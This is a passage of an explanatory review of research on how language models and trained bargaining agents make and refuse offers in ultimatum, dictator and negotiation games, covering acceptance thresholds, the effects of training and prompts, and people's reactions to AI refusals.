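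Liu and colleagues then gave the seller five buyers with more varied budgets and unrestricted opening bids. The trained seller reached a deal in 71% of negotiations, compared with 95% for GPT-5.1 and 96% for Kimi-K2.6. It still had the highest average reward, at 0.54, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.1 and 0.30 for Kimi-K2.6, because it sold at much better prices. Negotiations can also fail because buyers leave or the messages run out, so the 29% failure rate doesn't measure refusals alone. Someone who counted only failed deals might easily think the seller was punishing unfair bids, when it was being selective in a way that raised its profit.

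Reward training can also make a model less likely to give in when someone rejects its proposal. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) found that a small language model tended to concede a lot as soon as it met resistance. After training, it was more willing to reject bad proposals and hold a good position. In a game about dividing several items, the study links the improvement after a rejection to reinforcement learning, which suggests that reward rather than imitation caused it.

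### What carries over to the next negotiation

In the single-seller study, the buyer could not build a reputation for toughness. A rejection could influence the seller for the rest of the conversation, but the next negotiation began without any record of it. The seller's parameters never changed, so it could not learn that this buyer was tough. The multi-buyer study had the same limits. Both studies rewarded the agent for one negotiation at a time, so it could not gain by sacrificing one deal to improve the next. The Q-learning responders could gain from such a sacrifice because their estimates included rewards from later rounds.

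The side that does not learn can benefit in a similar way. During the deadlock in the single-seller study, the seller's refusals of extreme offers eventually led the buyer to open higher. The buyer retained what it had learned about the seller's limits in its parameters and used it in later negotiations. The seller's limits came from its cost, its instructions and its original training, so it had not learned to be tough in order to influence the buyer. The effect is close to what Akdeniz and van Veelen call commitment. A company that used one fixed bargaining model for all its sales might also benefit if its customers trained their own agents against that model.

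*EpiAgent* (2026) used self-play, in which both sides keep changing, to train a 3-billion-parameter language model as both buyer and seller in negotiations of up to ten turns. Each player privately received a bargaining style. A patient player concedes slowly and is willing to walk away, an urgent one seeks a quick agreement, and a balanced one is in between. Before acting, the model infers the other player's style from the conversation so far, and part of the training rewards inferences that help predict the next message.

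A player that rejects early offers may lead its opponent to conclude that it is patient and will accept only a better price. This works like a reputation for toughness, but it lasts for only one conversation because the opponent doesn't remember it in the next.

The model's guesses about its opponent's style helped it bargain. As a buyer facing an untrained opponent, it earned an average reward of 0.16 with its own guesses, 0.01 with random ones, and 0.20 when the researchers supplied the opponent's true style. The main results do not include rates of rejection or quitting, so they do not show whether better guesses made the model refuse more often.

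One untrained buyer refused too rarely. A player earns 0 if it makes no deal or agrees to the worst price it should accept, and a negative amount if it agrees to anything worse. In negotiations without rule violations, this buyer averaged −0.14, so it would have done better by quitting every time. The trained *EpiAgent* buyer averaged 0.09.

During self-play, a refusal can indirectly change the same model's later offers, because every negotiation contributes to the next update of its parameters. But training credits the refusal only with the reward from the negotiation in which it occurred. Any improvement in later offers that results from refusals is a side effect, as it probably was in Chang's experiment.

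Researchers could test whether reputation explains refusals by showing each new opponent an accurate record of the agent's earlier negotiations and rewarding the agent for its total earnings across all negotiations. A second group of agents would train with the same reward but with their records hidden. The last message of each negotiation would be the most informative, because a refusal there can no longer lead to a counteroffer. If reputation is the reason for refusing, only agents with visible records should learn to turn down a profitable price at that point.

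## Language models as responders and proposers in one-shot games

The bargaining agents in the previous section could reject an offer and still get a better one. A language model given a description of a single ultimatum game cannot make a counteroffer and will not meet the proposer again, and usually nobody pays or trains it according to its answer. If it refuses a positive offer, the cause must be its earlier training or the wording of the prompt.

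Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models on the ultimatum game with sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The proposer and the responder could each be an AI or a person. The model played for itself when the decision was an AI's and gave advice when it was a person's. Araujo and Uhlig ran each combination at least 50 times, always in a new conversation, and told the model to write a reason before its number.

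### Thresholds and offers of six models

The table gives each model's average acceptance threshold and average offer across all sums and match-ups.

| Model | Average threshold | Average offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 10.0% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 11.8% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (32 billion) | 16.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 36.3% | 67.9% |
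| Mistral 7B (7 billion) | 46.7% | 62.3% |

None of the average thresholds is between 20% and 30%, the range expected of a model that closely imitates people. GPT-5 mini would accept about two cents out of $10, so it hardly ever refuses. The two smallest models have the highest thresholds. They may be confusing the lowest share worth accepting with a fair share, since Mistral's answers centre on an even split, but the averages alone are not enough to confirm this.

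These are also stated thresholds, and a model may not act on them when it receives an actual offer. Araujo and Uhlig discarded incomplete or inconsistent answers, which left 597 responder answers from Llama 3.2 and 1,400 from Llama 3.3. Some averages therefore weight certain match-ups more than others.

### How the answers change with the sum

Araujo and Uhlig estimated how much each tenfold increase in the sum changed a model's answers. The next table uses their estimates to compare the smallest and largest sums.

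| Model | Threshold at $10 | Threshold at $10,000 | Offer at $10 | Offer at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 0.2% | 7% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 6% | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 | 20% | 3% | 15% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 24% | 4% | 41% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 | 43% | 29% | 83% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 47% | 70% | 54% |

The smallest shares that Gemma and DeepSeek accept are close to human ones at $10 and, like people's, fall as the sum grows. This is the study's best evidence that the models imitate people. Neither selfishness nor Fehr and Schmidt's utility function can explain the fall, because neither makes the smallest acceptable share depend on the sum. A responder willing to give up only a fixed amount of money to punish unfairness would also demand a smaller share of a larger sum, but DeepSeek's smallest acceptable offer rises from about $2.40 when the sum is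 $10 to about $380 when it is $10,000.

Llama 3.3 shows the opposite trend, almost entirely because of one match-up. When both players are AIs, its estimated threshold rises from 2% at $10 to 53% at $10,000. In the other three match-ups, it starts at about 7% and falls to nearly zero. Gemma's offers are just as strange. It advises a person facing an AI to offer almost nothing at $10 but about 86% at $10,000. These jumps look like reactions to particular combinations of words and numbers, since no consistent attitude to fairness or money would produce them.

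### Playing for itself or advising a person

The next table shows by how many percentage points the answers change when the model advises a person instead of playing for itself. The estimates hold the sum constant.

| Model | Threshold against an AI | Threshold against a person | Offer to an AI | Offer to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.0 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | −25.0 | +0.3 | −91.4 | −55.0 |
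| Gemma 3 | −12.0 | +5.5 | +15.0 | −17.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | −11.4 | no estimate | −20.0 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | +41.5 | −3.9 | +11.1 | −20.0 |
| Mistral 7B | −5.4 | −1.8 | +9.4 | −5.1 |

The models demand about as much from a human proposer whether they play or advise a person. Against an AI proposer, four models advise a person to accept less than the models demand when playing for themselves, while Llama 3.2 advises demanding far more. All six models recommend offering a human responder less than they offer when they play. Llama 3.3 changes most. It gives away nearly the whole sum when it plays for itself against another AI, but it advises a person in the same position to keep most of it.

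The models may be looking after the user's money, but the prompts also differ in other ways. Araujo and Uhlig called the game an "economic problem" when they asked the model for advice on an offer, but not when it played for itself. They also asked the model what the person should do when it was advising, and what it would do when it was playing. Both differences could prompt a textbook answer, in which the proposer offers little and the responder accepts it. Using the same introduction and verb in every prompt would show how much of the change depends on whose money is at stake.

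### Responder results for newer models

*Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro, and ran each combination ten times. All five demanded more for a person than for themselves, by 11 to 26 percentage points, whereas most of Araujo and Uhlig's models demanded the same or less. All five models' acceptance thresholds also fell as the sum grew. Their average offers ranged from 30% to 47%, without the extremes of GPT-5 mini or Llama 3.2.

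Gu concludes that training on human feedback leads models to behave as if they were human. The thresholds fit this explanation poorly, because a model that behaved as if it were human should demand as much when playing for itself as when acting for a person. A simpler possibility is that any mention of a person in the prompt makes the model's answer more like a person's. The models also offered human responders 4 to 25 points more than AI responders, which would make sense if they had learned that people refuse low offers more often than machines do.

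In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked named versions of recent models for the smallest part of $100 they would accept. They compared each model's answers with those of people who had played the game on the teaching platform MobLab. They report the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of dollars the model's answers would have to move for their distribution to match the human one.

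In a second task, the researchers first showed the model one person's choices from several other games, presented as the model's own past choices, and then asked it for a threshold. The table gives the distance in both tasks.

| Model | Game alone | After choices from other games |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.2 | 11.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 14.9 | 14.3 |
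| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.7 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.4 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4 | 8.9 |

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older GPT-4.1 probably accept almost any offer, as GPT-5 mini does, although a distance does not show whether a model demanded too much or too little. All three have a distance of exactly 32.4 for the game alone, which suggests that they gave the same answer almost every time. If a model's answer never varies, its distance is the average gap between that answer and people's thresholds. An answer of $1 would produce a distance of 32.4 if people demanded about $33 on average, and an answer of $50 would do so if they demanded about $18. The $33 average is closer to the threshold of about 3 units out of 10 in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, so the $1 answer is more likely.

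The second task shows that the GPT models can produce human-like thresholds. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given a person's choices in other games, its distance fell from 29.2 to 3.4. Its predictions of what a particular person would demand were still off by $14 on average, so it matched the spread of human thresholds better than it matched individuals. If its low threshold in the game alone came from a lack of information about how people play, a few choices from other games should not have been enough to correct it. More likely, the short description of the game leads it to answer as a player who wants money.

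Other evidence also suggests that models refuse less often than people. Ferraz and colleagues (2025), in *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, found that 17 open models accepted between 75% and 92% of offers, whatever personality the prompt gave them. These rates depend on how generous the offers were, so they don't measure the lowest offer the models would accept. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that prompts inducing sadness or disgust raised refusal rates in most models.

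### What an offer implies about expected refusals

If a proposer wants only money, we can infer from its offers how likely it thinks a refusal is, but offers above half require very unusual expectations. Llama 3.2 offers 68% on average and so keeps 32%, when it could offer half and keep 50%. Even if every responder accepted 68%, that offer would earn more on average only if more than 36% of responders refused an even split, which people hardly ever do.

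The models' written reasons are nonetheless mostly about refusal. When arguing for a generous offer, a model typically treats refusal as the main danger and gives up part of the sum to avoid it. Mistral advised one person to keep $1 out of $10 and give $9 to an AI, to make sure they received something. This makes more sense than an even split only if the AI would refuse $5 more than 80% of the time.

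Araujo and Uhlig first called the models' generous offers altruistic, but in the abstract of a revised version of their paper they attribute the offers to the risk of refusal. This explanation fits the models' written reasons better, but the offers are still not sensible, because the models weigh the risk of getting nothing far more carefully than the amount they give up to avoid it. Araujo and Uhlig also warn that the written reasons are weak evidence of how a model chose its offer. Some of these reasons include the claim that the ultimatum game is zero-sum, although a refusal leaves both players worse off. Others include a recommendation to play tit-for-tat, which requires more than one round.

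Another way to check a model's expectations is to compare its offers with its own threshold, the lowest offer it would accept. In a match between two AIs dividing $10, Llama 3.2 offers about 68% as the proposer but would accept about 23% as the responder. If it expected the other AI to respond as it does, it could keep more than twice as much. DeepSeek makes the opposite mistake when it advises people to offer an AI about 10%. Its own estimated threshold when responding to a person is between 13% and 27%, depending on the sum, so it would refuse the offer it recommends.

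### Offers when nobody can refuse

In the dictator game, the recipient cannot refuse the offer. Polachek and colleagues compared this game with the ultimatum game at five stakes, from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and told their ten models that they already had either nothing or 493 rupees. The researchers ran each combination 150 times. The table gives the average ultimatum offer and shows which models offered more when the responder could refuse.

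| Model | Average ultimatum offer | More than in the dictator game? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | no |
| GPT-4o | 34% | no |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | yes, except at the highest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | no |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | yes |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | no |

The villagers in the original Indian experiment offered 19% on average, about half the usual human figure. Their instructions were designed to elicit low offers so that researchers could observe how responders reacted. GPT-5.1's 45% is therefore far above the comparable human result, although it would be ordinary in other experiments.

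DeepSeek-R1 shows the clearest sign of making offers strategically. It almost always gives nothing in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, its most common offer is one rupee, but it often offers more. In one transcript, it first argues that a rational responder would accept one rupee out of 20, then notes that people reject low offers in experiments and considers offering five. It seems to offer money almost entirely because the responder can refuse, though most people would reject its average offer of 4%.

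Polachek and colleagues conclude that the five models without this pattern don't understand how the possibility of refusal changes the game. But these models may instead be relying on their instructions. In the ultimatum version, the proposer reads that a responder who wants to earn as much as possible should accept any positive amount, and that the lowest offer would then earn the proposer the most. A model that relies on this passage has no reason to expect a refusal. Testing the models without it would distinguish between the two explanations.

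A model that gives away half in the dictator game has little reason to offer more in the ultimatum game. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave away 46% in the dictator game under a neutral prompt. A similar ultimatum offer would not show whether the model had accounted for a possible refusal. But this cannot explain the results for the five models in the table, because they offered less when the responder could refuse.

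### The payoff that proposers give up

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money the models lose as proposers. They compared each offer with the lowest one the responder would accept, and expressed the loss as

(highest possible payoff − actual payoff) / highest possible payoff

The study assumed that a human responder's threshold, the smallest share they would accept, was 25%. On a $10 sum, the proposer could then keep at most $7.50. A proposer who offers $5 keeps $5 and gives up a third of that maximum. A proposer who offers $2 gives up all of it, because the responder refuses. For an AI responder, the study used the same model's average threshold for that sum and match-up.

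By this measure, losses range from 8% to 100%. GPT-5 mini loses 8% when it plays for itself against another AI, but 60% against a person. Llama 3.3 loses about 96% against either opponent because it gives nearly everything away. Gemma loses 100% when it advises a person facing another person, because it recommends offers far below 25%. In Gu's replication, the five chatbots gave up between 25% and 63%.

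These estimates count any offer below the threshold as refused, however small the gap, so a tiny difference in the offer can greatly change the estimated loss. GPT-5 mini appears to lose 96% when it advises a person facing an AI. It recommends offering less than 1% on average, and its own average threshold in that match-up is about 0.8%. Most of its offers fall just below the threshold and count as refused. If it had offered one percentage point more, the estimated loss would have been close to zero.

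The assumption about people also matters, because some people accept much less than 25% and others demand more. If 60% of people would accept 25% and all would accept half, an offer of 25% would earn the proposer an average of 0.6 × 75 = 45% of the sum, while an even split would earn 50%. The even split would be the better offer, but Araujo and Uhlig's method would still count it as giving up a third of the possible payoff. Using the range of thresholds found in experiments would give a fairer estimate. Offers of 90% would still score badly, and GPT-5 mini's advice to offer a person about 3% would score almost as badly as before.

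### Inferring inequity aversion from a threshold

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated the parameters of Fehr and Schmidt's utility function from the behaviour of Gemma-7B. They asked the model to divide sums of 2 to 10 units, with offers in whole units, and ran each configuration 100 times. They calculated α, the model's dislike of getting less than the other player, from the lowest offer it accepted more than half the time as responder, and β, its dislike of getting more, from its average offer as proposer.

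Their estimates are α = 0.454 and β = 0.542, compared with the typical human values they give of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. By these estimates, the model is less averse than people to getting the smaller share and more averse to getting the larger one. The estimates also violate Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that β is never larger than α.

The estimate of α is hard to reconcile with the model's behaviour. Corazzini and colleagues report that the model's acceptance threshold was close to one unit and that it accepted any positive offer. Accepting 1 unit out of 10 leaves the model 8 units behind the proposer, so acceptance is worth 1 − 8α. Refusal is worth 0, so the model would accept only if α were no higher than 0.125. At the estimated α of 0.454, the threshold would be 24% of the sum, and the model would refuse both 1 and 2 units.

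Smaller sums allow higher values of α. If the model accepts 1 unit out of 4, it is only 2 units behind, so α can be as high as 0.5. Averaging over sums of different sizes might therefore produce 0.454, but the result would depend on which sums the researchers chose. A completely selfish responder, with α at zero, would also accept one unit every time, so whole-unit offers from small sums cannot distinguish it from a responder with a mild dislike of inequality, though offers from a sum of 100 units could.

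Dictator gifts would be a better basis for estimating β than ultimatum offers. A proposer in the ultimatum game may offer half only because it expects the responder to refuse a smaller share, while the recipient in a dictator game cannot refuse.

Araujo and Uhlig's average thresholds, q, imply values of α = q/(1 − 2q) from 0.002 for GPT-5 mini to about 7 for Mistral. Llama 3.2 often demands more than half, which no value of α can explain. Within a single model, α can also change so much with the sum being divided that it describes an answer to one question rather than a lasting preference. When Gemma 3 advises one person facing another, its estimated threshold at $10 is 35%, which implies an α of 1.2. At $10,000, both the threshold and α are close to zero.

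Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to play the dictator game as either a generous or a selfish person. It gave away an average of 49% as the generous person and 22% as the selfish one. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find what differed inside the model between the two conditions. Adding this difference to the model's activity under a neutral prompt moved its gifts towards an even split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero.

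In the ultimatum game, the same intervention in the generous direction made the model offer more as proposer and demand more as responder. An altruistic responder would demand less, because refusing an offer also takes money from the proposer. The change looks more like a stronger preference for equal shares than altruism, and the features the researchers identified included some linked to words such as "split" and "equal".

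The intervention might also have simply made the model name larger amounts of money, since it raised contributions and investments in two other games as well. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with three arithmetic puzzles and found almost no change. But a puzzle has one correct answer, which leaves less room for such a bias than an open choice between 0 and 100. Asking the model how much it would keep would be a stronger test, because a preference for equal shares should then lower a selfish player's number.

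### Whether people accept refusals made on their behalf

A model that refuses an offer for a user gives up the user's money. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested whether people consider this less acceptable than a person refusing for themselves. They showed 1,505 US participants every split of 10 units, from 0 to 10 for the responder, and asked how socially appropriate it would be to refuse each one. For one group, both players were people. For another, a language model responded on a person's behalf, and for a third, a language model made the offer.

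Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common rating in their group. This method measures what people believe others approve of, which may differ from their own opinion. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

Niszczota and Antoniou had predicted that people would find refusals by a model less appropriate. The ratings did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.17) or for any single offer after correction for multiple tests. The largest difference was at an offer of zero, where participants rated the model's refusal 0.11 lower on a scale that spans 2 points. A separate regression did find small differences at offers of 0 and 2, so people may be slightly reluctant to let a model refuse very low offers.

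People were less tolerant of models that divide money. Participants considered it more appropriate to refuse a model's offer than a person's, but the difference was clear only when the offer gave the responder 6 units or more. They rated refusing a low offer about equally appropriate in both cases. In a separate dictator-game experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated a model's choice as less appropriate than the same choice by a person for eight of the 11 possible divisions. They still rated an even split as the most appropriate choice for both.

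The participants judging refusals had no money at stake in the game. Someone who loses $200 because a model refused an offer may be less approving, especially if the model never mentioned the lowest offer it would accept. An experiment could let people choose between a model that accepts every offer and one that refuses low offers, and then pay them according to the result. Of the models in Araujo and Uhlig's study, GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer for these users, while Mistral would often refuse less than half.

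## Imitation of human refusals through training text and feedback

GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer and Mistral demands nearly half, although both were trained on large amounts of human writing. Training on human text is therefore not enough to give a model the same acceptance threshold as people. The threshold also depends on which parts of that text influence the answer and how the developer trained the model afterwards.

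### How human behaviour reaches a model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in existing text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a fraction f of the passages in which someone offers $2 out of $10 continue with a refusal, and the model gives refusal a probability of p. Its average penalty is

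−f ln p − (1 − f) ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = f. A good predictor therefore refuses as often as the people in its training text, who may not be typical. An insulting offer makes a better story when someone turns it down, and hardly anyone writes about the dull offers that people accept. If 70% of such passages end in refusal but only half of real responders refuse, the model will learn 70%.

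Some training text describes the ultimatum game, including the usual $10, the two roles and the finding that people refuse low offers. A model could learn this finding from a textbook and repeat it when it recognises the game, without having learned anything about how people react to unfairness elsewhere.

Developers then usually train the model on people's ratings of its answers. If raters prefer accommodating answers, the model may learn to accept low offers and make generous ones. But raters also prefer correct answers, and when a question looks like an economics exercise, the expected solution is to accept any positive amount and offer as little as possible. Both preferences should make refusals rarer, but the first should raise the model's offers and the second should lower them.

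| What the model learned from | Smallest share accepted | Typical offer | Effect of disguising the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about how people treat each other | 20% to 30%, perhaps higher | 40% to 50% | little change |
| Accounts of the experiment | 20% to 30% | 40% to 50% | answers become less like people's |
| Ratings that favour agreeable answers | near zero | half or more | little change |
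| Ratings that favour correct answers | near zero | near zero | little change if the payoffs are clear |

### Simulated samples of people

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) was one of the first papers to give language models the ultimatum game, and it tested whether they could stand in for human subjects. Five GPT models were given a short story in which, for example, Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4. The story stopped just before her decision, and the researchers compared the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" as the next word. If a model gave "accept" 30% and "reject" 60%, they counted this as accepting one third of the time.

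The researchers tested every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10 with 10,000 pairs of names. They first checked only that the models would continue with one of the two words, to avoid tuning the wording to get the result they wanted. The largest model came close to the human pattern, almost always accepting offers of half or more and rarely accepting $0 or $1. The smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers at about the same rate.

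In the largest model, acceptance also depended strongly on gender. Simulated men accepted $2 from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man only 20% of the time. Experiments with people have found gender differences only sometimes. The model probably learned such a large gap from writing about men and women in general, which suggests it did more than repeat acceptance rates from published experiments.

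Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues had less success. Their 2024 paper, *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making*, describes an earlier study in which they tried 40 combinations of instructions and settings with GPT-3.5 and compared the results with classroom games. With suitable settings, the simulated proposers made offers much like the students'. No combination reproduced the students' responses to offers, and in the example the paper shows, the simulated responders' decisions hardly depended on the offer. This may be partly because Kitadai and colleagues told the model to make the decision itself, whereas Aher and colleagues had it continue a story about somebody else.

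The 2024 study removed the randomly generated personas and added GPT-4. Players divided 100 coins, each worth $100. Without further help, GPT-4 proposers nearly always offered exactly half, and GPT-4 responders were tougher than people. For offers just below half, their fitted acceptance rate was 40% or less, compared with about 70% for the students.

Kitadai and colleagues then showed GPT-4 ten real decisions as examples, and in another condition added a reason to each. Simulated responders now accepted almost every offer above 20 coins and refused almost every offer of 10 or fewer. When the examples included reasons, the most common offer was 40 coins in all but one setting. The researchers conclude that better reasoning moves the models towards the game-theoretic solution.

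The results only partly support this. A responder who refuses 10 coins gives up $1,000, which a selfish player would never do, and an offer of 40 coins is close to the human average. But the simulation did not reproduce the variation among people, who disagree about whether 20 or 30 coins is enough. The examples were also human decisions, so GPT-4 may have learned a threshold from them, and the experiment cannot distinguish that from an effect of reasoning.

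More recent models can often produce human-like thresholds, but only in some contexts. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol came close to people's thresholds only after Huang and colleagues showed it a person's choices in other games.

### What feedback training may change

Chatbots often recommend fewer refusals than people make. *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns* reports that the model advised refusal at most 10% of the time, while human refusal rates reached 40%. However, the model recommended refusal more often as offers became less fair.

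Refusals also became rarer at lower temperatures, a setting that makes a model's choice of words less random. The study describes the resulting advice as more rational in the game-theoretic sense, but a simpler explanation is available. For a choice between two words, if the probability of refusal is r at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T it becomes

r^(1/T) / (r^(1/T) + (1 − r)^(1/T))

Lowering a language model's sampling temperature makes its more likely answer even more likely. If a model refuses an offer 10% of the time at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces refusals to about 1%, but if it refuses 90% of the time, the same change raises refusals to about 99%. A drop in refusals at a lower temperature therefore doesn't show that the model reasoned any better.

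Some models' offers also fit the idea that feedback makes models agreeable. Llama 3.1 gives away an average of 46% in the dictator game, much more than people do. Zhang and colleagues note that this is close to what other studies have found for chatbots, including a 2024 comparison with people by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues. Llama 3.3 also fits, with an average offer of 44% and an acceptance threshold of 10%. GPT-5 mini, which offers 7.5% and would accept almost any offer, looks more like a model solving an exercise.

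Aher and colleagues found a possible sign of this second tendency when they had models simulate people guessing facts such as the melting point of aluminium. Newer models often made the simulated people give exactly the right answer, 660 degrees Celsius, which few people know. The researchers suspect that training models to be truthful caused this. Such training could also make simulated people accept unfair offers that a typical person would refuse, because accepting is the textbook answer in economics.

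It is less clear that raters would penalise refusals directly. The Americans in Niszczota and Antoniou's experiment considered it about as appropriate for a model to refuse a low offer as for a person. Feedback also does not always make a model too accepting. GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, refused more often than people did when Kitadai and colleagues tested it without examples.

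The models in all these comparisons also differ in size, training text or the prompts they were given. A better test would compare one model before and after feedback training. Before that training, the model may not follow instructions, so an experimenter could give both versions the unfinished stories of Aher and colleagues and read the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" directly. If the model refused less often after feedback training, that training would be responsible.

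### Telling memory from a general norm

Aher and colleagues acknowledge that their models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of the experiments they simulated. They therefore wrote new versions of three of the four experiments. For example, they made up 24 new sentences for a study of confusing sentences, and replaced Stanley Milgram's electric shocks with a different test of obedience to harmful orders. They did not write a new version of the ultimatum game, so its results could reflect memory of the experiment, a general norm about unfair treatment, or both.

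A disguised version of the ultimatum game would keep its structure but change everything that identifies it. For example, a promoter might propose how to share 137 concert tickets with a venue owner, who can either agree or cancel the whole allocation. A model that had learned a general norm should refuse about the same shares as before, while one that only recognised the classic experiment should refuse less often or less consistently.

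Another test would keep the familiar wording but change the effect of a refusal. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses still gets nothing, but the proposer keeps their share. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, found that people refused least in this version. A model that had learned why people refuse should also refuse less here, while one that only repeats the standard result might refuse as often as before.

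In the study of GPT-3.5's advice, the model almost never rejected unfair outcomes when they were simply options to choose from, rather than another person's proposals. This is evidence against a plain dislike of unequal payoffs, because the inequality was still there. It doesn't establish whether the refusals come from memory of the ultimatum game or from a norm, since removing the proposer also makes the task look less like that game.

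### Sadness and disgust

*Sparks of Rationality* tested whether emotions affect models' refusals as they affect people's. In human experiments, sadness and disgust both make responders refuse unfair offers more often. The researchers induced an emotion in a model either by describing it in the prompt or by adding a pattern associated with it to the model's internal activity, without changing the prompt.

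The model then played the responder with sums from $5 to $15. For each sum, the researchers tested every whole-dollar offer below half, for a total of 47 offers across all sums. Most models refused more often under sadness and disgust than in a neutral state. The main exception was the Instruct version of Olmo3-7B, where the effects were weaker or reversed.

*Sparks of Rationality* suggests that the effect may be so consistent because the ultimatum game and the influence of emotions on it are well represented in training data. The models' reasoning offers some support for this, since they tended to treat an emotion described in the prompt as a premise, reasoning in effect that a sad person would refuse and so they should too. Such prompts also often had exaggerated effects. In a separate gambling task, a model told that it was afraid refused almost every gamble, even very good ones.

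But coverage in the training data can't be enough. The endowment effect, in which people usually ask more to sell an object than they would pay to buy it, is among the best-known findings in behavioural economics, yet the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 asked about a third less to sell an object than it would pay for it. Among the responders, only the Instruct version of Olmo3-7B failed to show the usual effect, although it shares a base model, and therefore most of its training text, with the Think version. Later training evidently influences whether a model reproduces the behaviour described in its training text.

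The test also doesn't show whether the emotions made the models less tolerant of unfairness or more likely to reject any offer, because every offer was below half. Including even splits would settle this. For sadness, there is some evidence against a general bias towards rejection, because sad models also gave more in the dictator game, where the answer is an amount of money.

Even a model that copied these effects accurately might not share the main cause of people's refusals. Buskens and colleagues measured how prone people were to anger from their brain activity at rest, and how angry they were during the experiment from their facial expressions. They concluded that social preferences explained refusals better than emotions did.

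### Internal features that several games share

Zhang and colleagues derived a change to Llama 3.1 from its play in the dictator game. The change raised the lowest offer the model would accept in the ultimatum game, as well as the offers it made. If the model had stored the result of the ultimatum game as an isolated fact, changing how it plays another game should have had little effect on the offers it would accept.

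They repeated their comparison of the generous and selfish prompts using different sums and synonyms, and kept 2,048 features (0.024% of the total) that differed consistently. They then swapped these features' values between the two conditions to test whether the features affected the model's gifts.

Most of the effect came from 328 features that were relatively more active during multi-step reasoning tasks. When the model was playing a generous person, giving these features their values from the selfish condition lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same with 328 features chosen at random from the rest of the set lowered it by only 0.6 points. The full change also affected a trust game, where it raised the model's average investment from 16% to 43% of its money. The reverse change lowered the investment to 3%.

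This is evidence that the model uses some of the same internal features in several games, as it would if it had learned something general about sharing. It is weaker evidence that the model learned this from text outside economics, because the dictator and trust games are also standard experiments and often appear in the same textbooks as the ultimatum game.

Zhang and colleagues' feature labels also need some caution. They labelled a feature by the words it made more likely, and their list for fairness includes 40, 50 and 60 as well as words such as "equal". The list for self-interest includes 0 and "small". Since the model had to answer with a number, a feature that only made it more likely to answer 50 would count as a fairness feature.

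### People who refuse in order to train an AI

A developer can also record people's decisions in a game and train a program on them directly. This method assumes that people play as they normally would even when they know their decisions will be used for training. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this assumption with 213 online participants, who responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. About half learned that their answers would train an AI that they would meet in a later session.

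The participants who were training an AI refused offers of $1 to $3 more often than the others did. Refusing cost little, because participants received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Someone who refused $3 had a 1 in 24 chance of losing 15 cents, an average loss of about 0.6 cents. Participants would receive 15% in the later session, so a selfish participant might well have considered refusing a good investment in better offers.

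A second experiment removed that incentive for some people. A group of 107 who were told that only other participants would meet the AI they trained still refused more unfair offers than the 101 people in the control group, and about as many as the 127 who expected to meet the AI themselves. Their behaviour resembles the group reputation in Abbink and colleagues' experiment, where one responder gave up money to teach a lesson that benefited others. Treiman and colleagues point out that participants may have hoped others would do the same for them. The researchers did not explain how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess what a refusal would teach it.

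Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who had trained an AI continued to play differently in a later session, even though the researchers told them that their answers would no longer train anything. A developer therefore can't assume that people's choices return to normal once training ends.

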